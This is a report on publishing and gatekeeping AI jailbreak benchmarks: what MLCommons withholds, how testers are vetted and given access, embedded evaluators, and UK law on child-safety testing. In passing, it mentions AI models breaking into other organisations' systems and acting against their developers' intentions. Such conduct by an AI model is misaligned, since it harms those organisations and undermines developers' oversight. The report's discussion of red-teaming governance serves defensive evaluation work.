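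The grader's mistakes add uncertainty that none of these ranges include. Maple and colleagues compared it with human judgements of 859 answers, most of them by a single person. The grader passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. It can't have flagged safe answers that often in the benchmark, because the overall unsafe rate would then have been at least 37.9%, about twice what the team reported. The 859 answers may have been unusually hard to judge. Nobody knows the grader's error rate on the answers behind the published results.

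### What MLCommons published and withheld

Maple and colleagues made a separate decision about nearly every part of the benchmark.

| Part | Public | For authorized reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | The practice set they came from | Which attacks went with which prompts |
| Attacks | The classification of attacks | The names of the attacks used and the finished text |
| Attack code | A general account of the method | The code and its settings |
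| Grader | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and the thresholds |
| Recorded outputs | Totals | Every answer, with the human graders' notes |
| Results | Each model's overall grade and resilience gap, and pooled results for each type of harm and attack | Each model's results for each type of harm and attack |

The reviewers are "authorized auditors and researchers", who work under conditions that MLCommons controls. The paper gives no criteria for authorization, so most outsiders still have to take the restricted parts on trust.

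The team made a mistake that an outsider could hardly have discovered without the attacks' names. A small model from Alibaba helped generate one of the attacks and was also among the eight models tested, which may have made it look weaker than it was. The team noticed the overlap after the tests, disclosed it and calculated that it would not have changed the model's grade.

MLCommons withholds some results to prevent misuse and others because they are not accurate enough. It currently withholds each model's results on each of the 11 types of harm for the second reason. A member organization proposed publishing such sensitive figures only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. It can't yet calculate margins that include the grader's mistakes, but it plans to publish most of these results once it can.

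Even then, it expects to keep weapons results pooled because the worst case is catastrophic, but to report child sexual exploitation results for each model because organizations that respond to abuse would use them. They might want to know which models are most likely to have produced new abuse material.

MLCommons's decision to treat child-exploitation and weapons results differently is open to challenge. A list of the models that fail most often on child exploitation could also help offenders, and buyers and regulators have good uses for a weapons ranking. MLCommons can still defend the decision, because a specific group asked for the child-safety figures and a mistake about weapons could kill far more people.

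FAR.AI publishes the kind of ranking that MLCommons withholds. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warned that an attacker refused by one model can try another. That is a reason to pressure the weakest developers, but it's also why a ranking might help attackers.

Both policies make sense for the models each organization tested. FAR.AI tested closed models, whose developers can fix a weakness, so its ranking becomes less useful to attackers once they do. MLCommons tested open-weight models, and a ranking of those stays accurate as long as people keep the files. Neither organization gives this as its reason, but the difference suggests a workable rule for weapons results. Testers would name closed models after warning their developers, and pool the results for open-weight ones. A company choosing an open-weight model would lose some information, though whoever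 holds the test could answer the company privately.

MLCommons gave every developer 14 days' notice before publishing. Developers could keep their model's results out only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

### Technical ways to hold material back

The simplest method is to divide the prompts at random and keep one half private. If a model fails on 5% of the public half and 20% of the private half, and both halves are large, its developer has probably trained on the public prompts. But testing a closed model sends the private prompts to its developer, which can keep a copy unless it has agreed not to. Testers therefore need such an agreement or a supply of new prompts.

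Hashing can protect some answer keys. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the only practical way to recover the text is to guess it. A publisher can release fingerprints of the correct answers, and a user can check whether a model's answer produces the same one. This works for a long password or a string hidden in a hacking exercise. It fails for multiple choice, because a user can try all four options. It also fails for written explanations, which make up most answers in a refusal-bypass test, because moving one comma changes the fingerprint completely.

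Hashes are more useful for proving that a private test suite hasn't changed. The holder publishes a hash of the whole suite before testing begins. An auditor who later sees the suite can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody removed the prompts on which a favoured model did badly. Researchers can use the same method to prove when they found an attack without revealing it.

A holder can also run the tests on its own server and return only the scores. MLCommons plans to offer its benchmark as a service. The customer never receives the attack code, but the prompts still pass through the customer's model and may appear in its logs. A customer with unlimited runs can keep adjusting a filter until the score improves, even without reading the prompts. The holder can reduce both problems by limiting the number of runs, reporting broad grades and changing some of the prompts each time.

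Sometimes the developer won't share its model and the holder won't share its prompts. A secure enclave is meant to let them run the test anyway. It is a sealed area inside a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Both sides agree on a testing program. The chip then produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, and each side checks that statement before sending its encrypted material. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

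Enclaves depend on the chip's security, and researchers have broken several commercial designs. Enclaves also make it hard to investigate a strange result, since nobody can look inside. In a weapons test, an expert may have to read the answers to tell whether they are correct. The two sides could let one expert do this in a guarded room, but they would then be trusting a person again.

Click-through gates are the weakest of these methods. A visitor ticks a box, perhaps gives a name and a purpose, and downloads the files. A criminal can invent a name if nobody checks it, and an honest user can still put a copy somewhere public. If 500 people download a suite and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. For reference answers in biology, a gate would be almost the same as open publication. It is still worth having for less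 dangerous prompts, because it keeps out many of the programs that collect web pages for training data, gives the publisher a list of people to contact if something goes wrong, and binds honest users to its terms.

### A worked decision

Suppose a university team has built a suite of 300 seed prompts for text models: 120 about cyberattacks and 60 each about chemical weapons, biological weapons and child exploitation. It has ten attacks, seven from published papers and three of its own. It plans to test three closed models and three open-weight ones. The team wants other researchers to be able to check its work and small companies to be able to use some of it.

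It considers the worst realistic harm from each part, using the same six questions as MLCommons. It then asks who would need the part and whether something safer would serve them just as well. It reaches the following decisions.

| Part | Public | Approved testers | Kept by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 105 on cyberattacks and weapons | None | The other 195 |
| Attacks | The names of the seven published ones | Finished text for cyber prompts | The three new ones, and finished text for weapons prompts |
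| Attack code | Code that sends prompts and calculates rates | Code that applies the seven published attacks to cyber prompts | Everything else |
| Grader | Scoring rules, error rates and a simple refusal checker | None | The full grader's instructions and thresholds |
| Reference answers | None | None | Checklists for chemistry and biology |
| Recorded outputs | Totals | None | All answers, open to an outside auditor |

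The seed prompts take the most work. The 120 cyber prompts are plain requests without technical detail, so the team publishes a random 60 and keeps the other 60 private. Two specialists read the 120 weapons prompts and mark 30 that mention something a beginner wouldn't know. The team withholds those 30 and publishes a random 45 of the remaining 90. It can then compare the 105 public prompts with the 105 it kept private at random. It leaves the 30 marked prompts out of that comparison because they differ from the rest.

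The team publishes none of the 60 child-exploitation prompts, only a description of the kinds of request they cover. Developers can ask the team to test their models, so publishing the wording would bring little benefit. The team won't run these prompts until it has legal advice.

MLCommons keeps even the names of its attacks secret. The team names its seven attacks, because developers can already read the papers and train against the attacks, and other researchers can't interpret the results without knowing which ones it used. But it doesn't say which attacks worked best on weapons prompts, since that would save an attacker some searching. It reports the three new attacks privately to the developers of the closed models. It sets no date for publishing the new attacks, because nobody can patch the open-weight models.

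The attack code can be divided with almost no loss. The part that sends requests, saves answers and calculates rates is ordinary software, and publishing it lets others find errors in the arithmetic. A criminal would want the part that creates attacks. Approved testers get the cyber version of that part so they can check their fixes.

The team avoids writing most of the reference answers. For cyberattacks, it runs the model's code on an isolated machine to see whether it works. For chemistry and biology, the specialists write short checklists instead of complete answers. The checklists are still hazardous, so the team keeps them on one offline computer and never sends them to anyone.

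The team sends each of the 240 prompts it runs to six models, once plain and once with each of ten attacks, which produces 15,840 answers. A few of these answers may be more dangerous than anything the team wrote. The team publishes counts, and it encrypts the answers and stores them for an auditor whom the university, not the team, will choose.

The team reports cyber results for all six models and weapons results for each of the three closed ones, after giving the developers time to respond. It gives a range with every figure. If a closed model fails on six of the 60 plain biology prompts, for example, the team reports 10% with a range of about 5% to 20%, and notes that the range doesn't account for grading errors. It combines the weapons results for the three open-weight models into one figure. If it had tested only one open-weight model, it would have had to withhold that model's weapons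 result and also the total for all the models, because a reader could have subtracted the closed models' results from the total to find the withheld one.

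## Deciding who may run the tests

A publisher who reserves attack code for "approved testers" needs to say who approves them and on what grounds. MLCommons has published no criteria for authorizing people to see its restricted material. People who want the most dangerous tests kept under "institutional oversight" are often just as vague, even though a well-known institution may store its jailbreaks where any student can open them.

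### Eight criteria

An approver can break institutional oversight down into eight criteria and ask for evidence of each.

| Criterion | What an approver can ask to see |
|---|---|
| Legal responsibility | A person or organization that has signed for the material and could pay for damage |
| Subject expertise | Past work on the same type of harm and, for weapons tests, someone who can tell whether an answer is correct |
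| Staff vetting | A list of everyone with access, with the date and type of each background check |
| Data security | Where the files are, who can open them and a log of who did |
| Independent review | Approval of the test plan by somebody outside the team |
| Freedom from conflicts | All money, contracts, shares and close personal ties linking the tester to the developer |
| Incident reporting | A written plan that says whom the tester will tell about a leak, and how soon |
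| Outside audit | A recent report by an auditor who compared the tester's promises with its records |

An independent reviewer reads the plan before testing starts and can stop the tests from going ahead, whereas an outside auditor checks afterwards whether the team did what it promised.

Other industries have already worked out how to handle much of the data security. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest borrowing three practices: accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each person opened, and rules that limit people to the files their work requires. They also suggest that developers screen and escort any testers who have to visit, and have them read sensitive documents in a dedicated room.

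Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with because the field is small. NPR reported an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organizations worldwide. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its own staff have close personal relationships with AI company employees. It also uses companies' models for free, which it says gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, though it takes no other payment from them. An approver who rejected every tester with ties to a developer might have few competent testers left.

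Banning some ties and requiring disclosure of the rest is more practical. A group of evaluators took this approach in an open letter described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They argued that evaluators working inside a developer should have no other significant commercial business with it. Under that standard, testers must disclose a shared office, and a large consulting contract disqualifies them.

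A high mark on one criterion shouldn't make up for failing another. For example, a distinguished virologist who keeps answers about weapons on a home laptop is a poor choice to hold them. The approver should be more or less strict depending on the material.

### What laboratory accreditation would cover

Many industries already have a system for approving testers. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories, including those that measure lead in drinking water. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to examine a laboratory's work and then accredits it for a specific list of tests.

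The standard requires a legally responsible organization, competent staff, impartiality, confidentiality, suitable methods and good records. Laboratories must also evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements, which many published jailbreak studies fail to do. An accredited laboratory would therefore meet the criteria for legal responsibility and expertise, provided its accreditation covered the right kind of test. It would also partly meet the criteria for conflicts and audit.

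It would leave large gaps elsewhere. The confidentiality rules mainly protect customers' secrets, whereas a leaked biological test suite endangers the public. The standard doesn't require background checks for criminal or security risks, or a warning to the government if someone steals an attack. A second standard, ISO/IEC 27001, covers how organizations manage information security and would fill part of the gap.

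Accreditation also requires a method that has been shown to work. In MLCommons' own check, its automated grader wrongly flagged so many safe answers that a water laboratory with the same error rate would struggle to get accredited. Expert jailbreakers are even harder to assess because they improvise, so two good ones may find different flaws in the same model. ISO/IEC 17025 suits an automated suite with fixed prompts and settings, but ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, would probably suit expert attacks better because it allows professional judgement.

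Laboratories often analyse identical samples and compare their results, and AI testers could adopt this practice immediately. A developer could freeze a model and its filters and let five testers run the same test suite. If four reported attack success rates between 11% and 13% and the fifth reported 31%, somebody should find out what the fifth did differently before anyone relied on its other results.

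Compliance with either ISO standard would not show whether the developer gave the tester enough time. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, wrote the AEF-1 standard to address this gap. It sets minimum operating conditions and calls for evaluators to disclose their access and conflicts of interest. Several organizations have adopted it voluntarily, but they report on their own compliance.

Even so, the disclosures are useful. NPR described one by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The standard didn't get SecureBio more time, but it gave readers a reason to treat the results with caution.

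### How much access a tester needs

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. They propose three levels of access, each including everything in the level below.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Black-box: send requests and read answers, including from versions without refusal training or filters | Grey-box: also retrain the model, see the probability of each word and see the filters' verdicts | White-box: also inspect and change the model's internal workings, and test the filters separately |
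| Training data | Which topics the developer included or excluded | No more than Level 1 | Detailed contents |
| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list, the filters' design and their performance | No more than Level 1 | Exact thresholds and the data used to train refusals |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
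| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A release that depends on the result |

The levels are an interpretation of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under which developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term it doesn't precisely define. Charnock and colleagues think Level 1 matches the Code's lowest standard, though they accept that others could read it differently. They also think leading developers could offer Level 2 now. When they wrote, in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

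Developers often give evaluators less time than even the lowest level calls for. Outside evaluators got one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the paper, and SecureBio got four days with Astra. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. More information doesn't help much if evaluators don't have time to read it. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, and some hidden flaws are very hard to find without it, however long the test lasts.

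The paper is about capability evaluations, and a refusal-bypass test can often start from an ordinary account. But two features of Level 2 would make bypass tests much more informative. Testers who can see the filters' verdicts can tell whether a filter blocked a request or the model declined it. Access to the probability of each word would also let them measure rare failures that they might never observe directly.

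Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 1,000 tries. A tester would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, since 1 − 0.999^3000 is about 0.95. If she could see the model's probability for each successive word of that answer, she could multiply them to calculate how likely the answer is. This works only for answers she thinks of checking, so she would still have to run ordinary tests.

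Greater access also lets a malicious tester do more harm. Even Level 1 includes a version of the model without its refusal training, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a model for help with a cyberattack. An approver should require much stricter vetting for Level 1 than for a protected customer account, and keep the model on the developer's servers in both cases.

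### Four ways to choose testers

Governments and developers choose testers in four main ways, and the choice affects who pays and who learns the results.

| | Government institute | Evaluator chosen by the developer | Auditor under law | Verified individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the tester? | The government, though the developer decides whether to cooperate | The developer | A regulator, or the developer under rules set by law | The developer or a body it trusts |
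| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The developer or the evaluator | Usually the developer | The individual, unless a bounty covers the work |
| What access does the tester get? | Often unreleased models and details of the safeguards | Whatever the agreement allows | Whatever the law requires | An account with some restrictions lifted |
| Who sees the results? | The developer and the government, then the public in part | The developer, then the public after any redactions | The developer and whomever the law names | The developer, and the public if the terms allow |

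### Government institutes and the British access dispute

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for money, and it can vet its staff as thoroughly as the rest of the civil service does. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) extended its voluntary testing program, which already included OpenAI and Anthropic, to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Rozen and Godoy reported at the time that the companies had agreed to quite different things. Anthropic had supplied documents about known vulnerabilities, as well as released and unreleased models. Google DeepMind promised its proprietary models and data, while Microsoft spoke of building shared datasets but didn't name a model.

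Through the program, CAISI found ways around Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic says it has fixed the flaws. CAISI also worked with OpenAI on a weakness in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. Charnock and colleagues report that both companies have given CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute details of their filters' design and scores, which few other outsiders get.

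But this access is voluntary, and the institute's own government might not control it. Anthropic did not give the British institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only certain US organizations could use it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September 2026, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

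On September 24, Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed this. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported that the stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Mint suggests that Anthropic was following this request when it withheld Mythos 5.1, but the company hasn't said so.

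In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name all the others. The Indian Express quoted him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American request was defensible in itself, because a government might want to repair its own systems before giving anyone else access to a new model that is very good at hacking. A short delay would do little harm if the developer also held back the public release. But if customers got the model before the British testers did, the public would lose the benefit of the institute's expertise. A system that relies on one national institute would have no replacement if that institute lost access. Approving institutes in two or three countries would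 help, though a single American order could still cut off all the foreign ones.

### Evaluators whom the developer chooses

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company for weeks or months. In September 2026, after models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organizations' systems, Anthropic promised such evaluators access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

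On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations will mostly investigate whether models act against their developers' intentions, and will do very little to test whether customers can jailbreak the models. The published terms are still a good guide to how much control a developer will give up.

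Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests, with access to a handful of models. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and office space. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version.

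Apollo has more time. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the pilot's terms. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal weakened its conclusions.

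That right to describe the limits helps readers tell untested claims from those that survived testing, but it doesn't produce the missing evidence. By December, researchers at the safety group Nightingale thought the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Other critics objected to OpenAI's control of the scope. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited a footnote in which OpenAI said that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Nightingale's founder complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.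 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz's verdict seems fair. He welcomes the agreements, because nobody forced OpenAI to make them and the partners are credible, but says they don't fulfil Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than assessment, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the program to a different commitment, the voluntary White House accord that it and five other companies signed in September.

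Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has almost the opposite problem. Accenture's staff will get employee-like access, but Anthropic pays for their work. The two companies have also run a joint group since December 2025 to sell Anthropic's products to other businesses. Tom's Guide reports that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. An evaluator with that much business at stake has a strong reason to avoid embarrassing its client. Anthropic says standards for evaluators' funding and reporting are still unsettled, and that it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

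Transluce can see only what OpenAI allows, though it has little financial reason to please OpenAI. Accenture can see a great deal but has a financial reason to please Anthropic. An approver should therefore check an evaluator's financial ties separately from the scope of its access. One solution would be for developers to pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire evaluators, with a minimum scope that no single developer can reduce.

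Embedding evaluators at a developer matters less for refusal-bypass tests than for the work embedded evaluators are doing now. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the summer's incidents, which arose earlier in development. But a jailbreak test has to be run on the finished product with its filters on. The tester would benefit more from 20 business days of testing and the right to publish than from working on site.

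Developers can reasonably ask assessors to delay publishing their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is ordinary coordinated disclosure, as long as it has an end date and the developer can't use it to change the conclusions.

### Auditors under law

A law could give testers access that a developer can't withdraw, but NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required outside evaluations of AI models and that the EU only recommended them. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about time and access than most documents, but it applies only to companies that sign it.

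Several American states have moved towards requiring audits. The measures examined in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report incidents and, in some states, undergo audits. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a bill that would require an independent evaluation of each type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. A New York bill would give outside verifiers access to unredacted documents.

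California lawmakers have considered two bills that would regulate AI auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have a defence in some lawsuits. If developers could choose their certifier, the most lenient one might get the most business.

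None of this guarantees a good jailbreak test. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety framework even if no one tried to break the safeguards. New York and Massachusetts cover only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company could release a dangerous open-weight model without an audit. Congress might also overrule the states. A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers.

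An audit law would improve refusal-bypass testing most if it required the test itself, set a minimum time for it, and let the regulator choose the tester, whom the developer could still pay.

### Verified individuals

Developers can also approve people one at a time. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that a model refuse sensitive requests by default and answer them for users with the right credentials. In biology, for example, an identity check might give access to moderately risky material, while the most dangerous material would require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul puts the cost of existing identity checks at under $2 per user. He estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests.

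Nobody has tested the proposal. An identity check doesn't show what someone intends, although it may deter misuse and helps investigators afterwards. Wybitul acknowledges that linking names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance. He notes that some countries don't issue the necessary certificates, and suggests approving researchers there by hand until they have another route.

A trusted account of this kind is also unsuitable for measuring refusals. If the developer lifts the safeguards for a verified user, she can no longer test whether they work. She needs an account with all the usual safeguards, and a safe harbor so that the developer won't close the account when she tries to bypass them.

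Verification can exclude capable people without institutional backing. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* asks developers to define "vetted" in writing so that such people can qualify. This would take developers little effort, and rejected applicants would at least know what to fix.

### Scoring three applicants

Suppose three applicants ask for a test suite's restricted material. A university laboratory wants the cyber attack code and the answer checklists for biology. It has 12 staff, including two virologists, and one developer provides a third of its funding. A solo researcher wants the cyber attack code. Over four years she has reported 14 serious jailbreaks to developers without leaking any of them. The maintainer of a free testing tool wants the same code to include in the tool's next version.

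The approver scores each criterion from 0 to 2, where 0 means the applicant doesn't meet it, 1 partly and 2 fully.

| Criterion | University laboratory | Solo researcher | Tool maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal responsibility | 2: the university signs | 1: she signs but couldn't pay for serious damage | 0: the project has no legal owner |
| Subject expertise | 2: both cyber and biology | 2: cyber only | 2: cyber only |
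| Staff vetting | 1: checks staff but not visiting students | 2: passed a background check | 0: volunteers join under any name |
| Data security | 1: encrypted, but on a shared server | 1: encrypted, but on her own laptop | 0: everything goes into a public download |
| Independent review | 2: an ethics board reads each plan | 0: nobody reads her plans | 1: other volunteers review changes |
| Freedom from conflicts | 1: discloses its developer funding | 1: discloses her bounty income | 2: takes no developer money |
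| Incident reporting | 1: a general plan for data breaches | 1: a promise, but nobody would notice if she broke it | 1: a public address for reporting flaws |
| Outside audit | 1: covers finances only | 0: none | 1: anyone can inspect the code, but not who uses it |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 7 |

The total scores are almost useless. The researcher and the maintainer are one point apart, even though the researcher has kept every secret she was given and the maintainer intends to publish the material. The approver instead sets minimum scores on each criterion for each kind of material. For cyber attack code, an applicant needs a 2 for expertise and at least a 1 for everything else. For the biology checklists, an applicant needs a 2 for everything except conflicts of interest, where a disclosed and limited tie is acceptable.

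The university qualifies for the cyber code but not for the checklists, because it scores only 1 each for vetting, data security, incident reporting and audit. It could probably fix all four within months by keeping the checklists on an offline computer, vetting the few people who need them, writing a plan for handling leaks and hiring an outside auditor. An approver who judged the university by name alone might have sent the checklists to the shared server.

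The solo researcher doesn't qualify because nobody reviews her plans or audits her work. She can't easily fix this herself, but the university or publisher approving access could let her work on a supervised system, where its staff can review her plans and its auditor can check the logs. She would then qualify for the cyber code without joining an institution. She still wouldn't get the biology checklists, because she lacks the expertise to use them. An approver that wants skilled independent researchers should budget for such a system.

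The approval should name the people and material it covers and the date it expires, so that a new student at the university doesn't automatically get access and the researcher can't rely on a good record indefinitely. It wouldn't cover running child-exploitation prompts, which can require separate legal permission, such as the authorised tester status that Britain is introducing.

The maintainer can't qualify while he plans to include the code in a public download. But he doesn't need the code, because he can release the tool to everyone without any attacks in it and add a feature that lets approved testers load their own attack code on their own computers.

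## Getting legal permission for child-safety tests

An approver can give a tester the files for a child-safety test but can't make it legal to run the test. A tester usually commits no crime by getting a chatbot to explain how to attack a power grid, although the resulting document is dangerous. But she may commit a serious crime if she gets an image generator to produce a sexual picture of a child, even if she works for the company that built the model and is trying to fix it.

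In Britain, child abuse images are illegal even if the child doesn't exist. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that making, possessing or sharing AI-generated abuse images was already illegal. Making an image is a separate offence from possessing one, so a tester who deletes the file at once may still have broken the law. Skilled testers face a greater legal risk because they get models to produce these images more often.

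The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said companies were "legally blocked" from these tests or faced significant legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, also said testers could commit an offence even if they created such images inadvertently.

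Text-only tests carry less risk, but some remains. In Britain it is an offence to possess advice on sexually abusing children, and a jailbroken chatbot might write such advice.

### The British testing defence

On November 12, 2025, the government proposed amending the Crime and Policing Bill to give testers a new legal defence. The bill already contained a narrower power to authorise tests of models for CSAM. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the amendment would also cover advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. The bill received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, and the two sections on testing came into force on June 29.

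Those sections did not make any test legal. They gave the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, a power to create the defence later. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a lawful test still requires several steps:

1. The minister drafts regulations that create the defence, after consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on anything within their powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft.
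3. The minister authorises a particular tester, which needs no vote in Parliament.
4. The tester runs a test that falls within the regulations and the authorisation.

By mid-November 2026 there was no public sign that the government had made the regulations or authorised anyone. Until it does both, a company that runs one of these tests has no defence under the Act.

The Act doesn't specify who can qualify. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers, and the memorandum added civil servants. A university or an independent researcher could also qualify. The Act includes no criteria for applicants to meet and no right to appeal a refusal, but the regulations could add both.

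The tester must be investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or testing whether it can be used that way. The defence can extend to anything done "in connection with" such a test, which probably includes keeping an image until a grader has seen it. It less clearly covers training a filter on the images afterwards, because that is repair rather than testing. A developer that wants to do this should get written permission.

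The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. In a November 2025 debate, the minister promised "rigorous conditions" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government also planned to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design support for the researchers and protections against leaks.

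The government left the details until later because the conditions will be technical and may have to change quickly. That is reasonable, but it meant Parliament approved the power without knowing who would get the defence or on what terms. A committee of the Scottish Parliament decided in January 2026 to send the British government questions about it.

The defence can cover only the offences listed in the Act. The list for England and Wales is long, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists.

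| Material | Offences the defence can cover in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| CSAM | Making, sharing or possessing photographs or realistic AI images; possessing prohibited drawings and similar images; possessing or supplying a model adapted to generate CSAM; possessing a guide to abusing children |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing it; possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation |
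| Intimate images of adults | Sharing one without consent; creating a fake one; asking somebody to create a fake one |
| Obscene or indecent material in general | Publishing obscene material; sending indecent messages over a public network |

The list doesn't include the offence, created by the same Act, of possessing or publishing realistic pornography in which a participant is, or pretends to be, under 16. That offence hasn't come into force, though, and the minister can add it to the list with Parliament's approval. A British defence also doesn't protect anyone from foreign law, which matters if the model runs on servers in Virginia or a reviewer works in California.

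The Act also made unauthorised tests riskier for companies. Since June 29, a company is generally also guilty of an offence if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within her authority. A head of safety who orders an illegal test could therefore expose her employer to prosecution.

### What the abuse figures count

The government announced the defence alongside IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated CSAM had risen from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025. Each report is a webpage, which may contain one image or hundreds.

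The phrase "more than doubled" applies to webpages, not images. The number of individual images and videos fell over the same months, from 6,459 to 5,560. But the most severe category, which includes penetrative sexual activity and sadism, grew from 2,621 items to 3,086, or from 41% of the total to 56%.

Later figures point to rapid growth, especially in video. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies that it had found 13 the year before. IWF analysts also found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first six months of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

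American figures are much larger because they count reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house. US law requires online companies to report apparent CSAM to it. NCMEC recorded about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. A report may concern an AI-generated picture, a request a chatbot refused, or an old photograph a company found while screening its training data. Amazon's screening produced a large share of the 2025 reports, so the rise doesn't show that offenders generated a hundred times as many images as in 2023.

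None of these counts measures how often the safeguards on commercial models fail. Offenders can adapt an open-weight model without needing a jailbreak, and the government's factsheet describes people selling such models to one another. The figures are a good reason to take the problem seriously, but a developer has to test its own product to find out whether it contributes.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

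The British law permits testing but does not require it. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted testing to be mandatory for developers.

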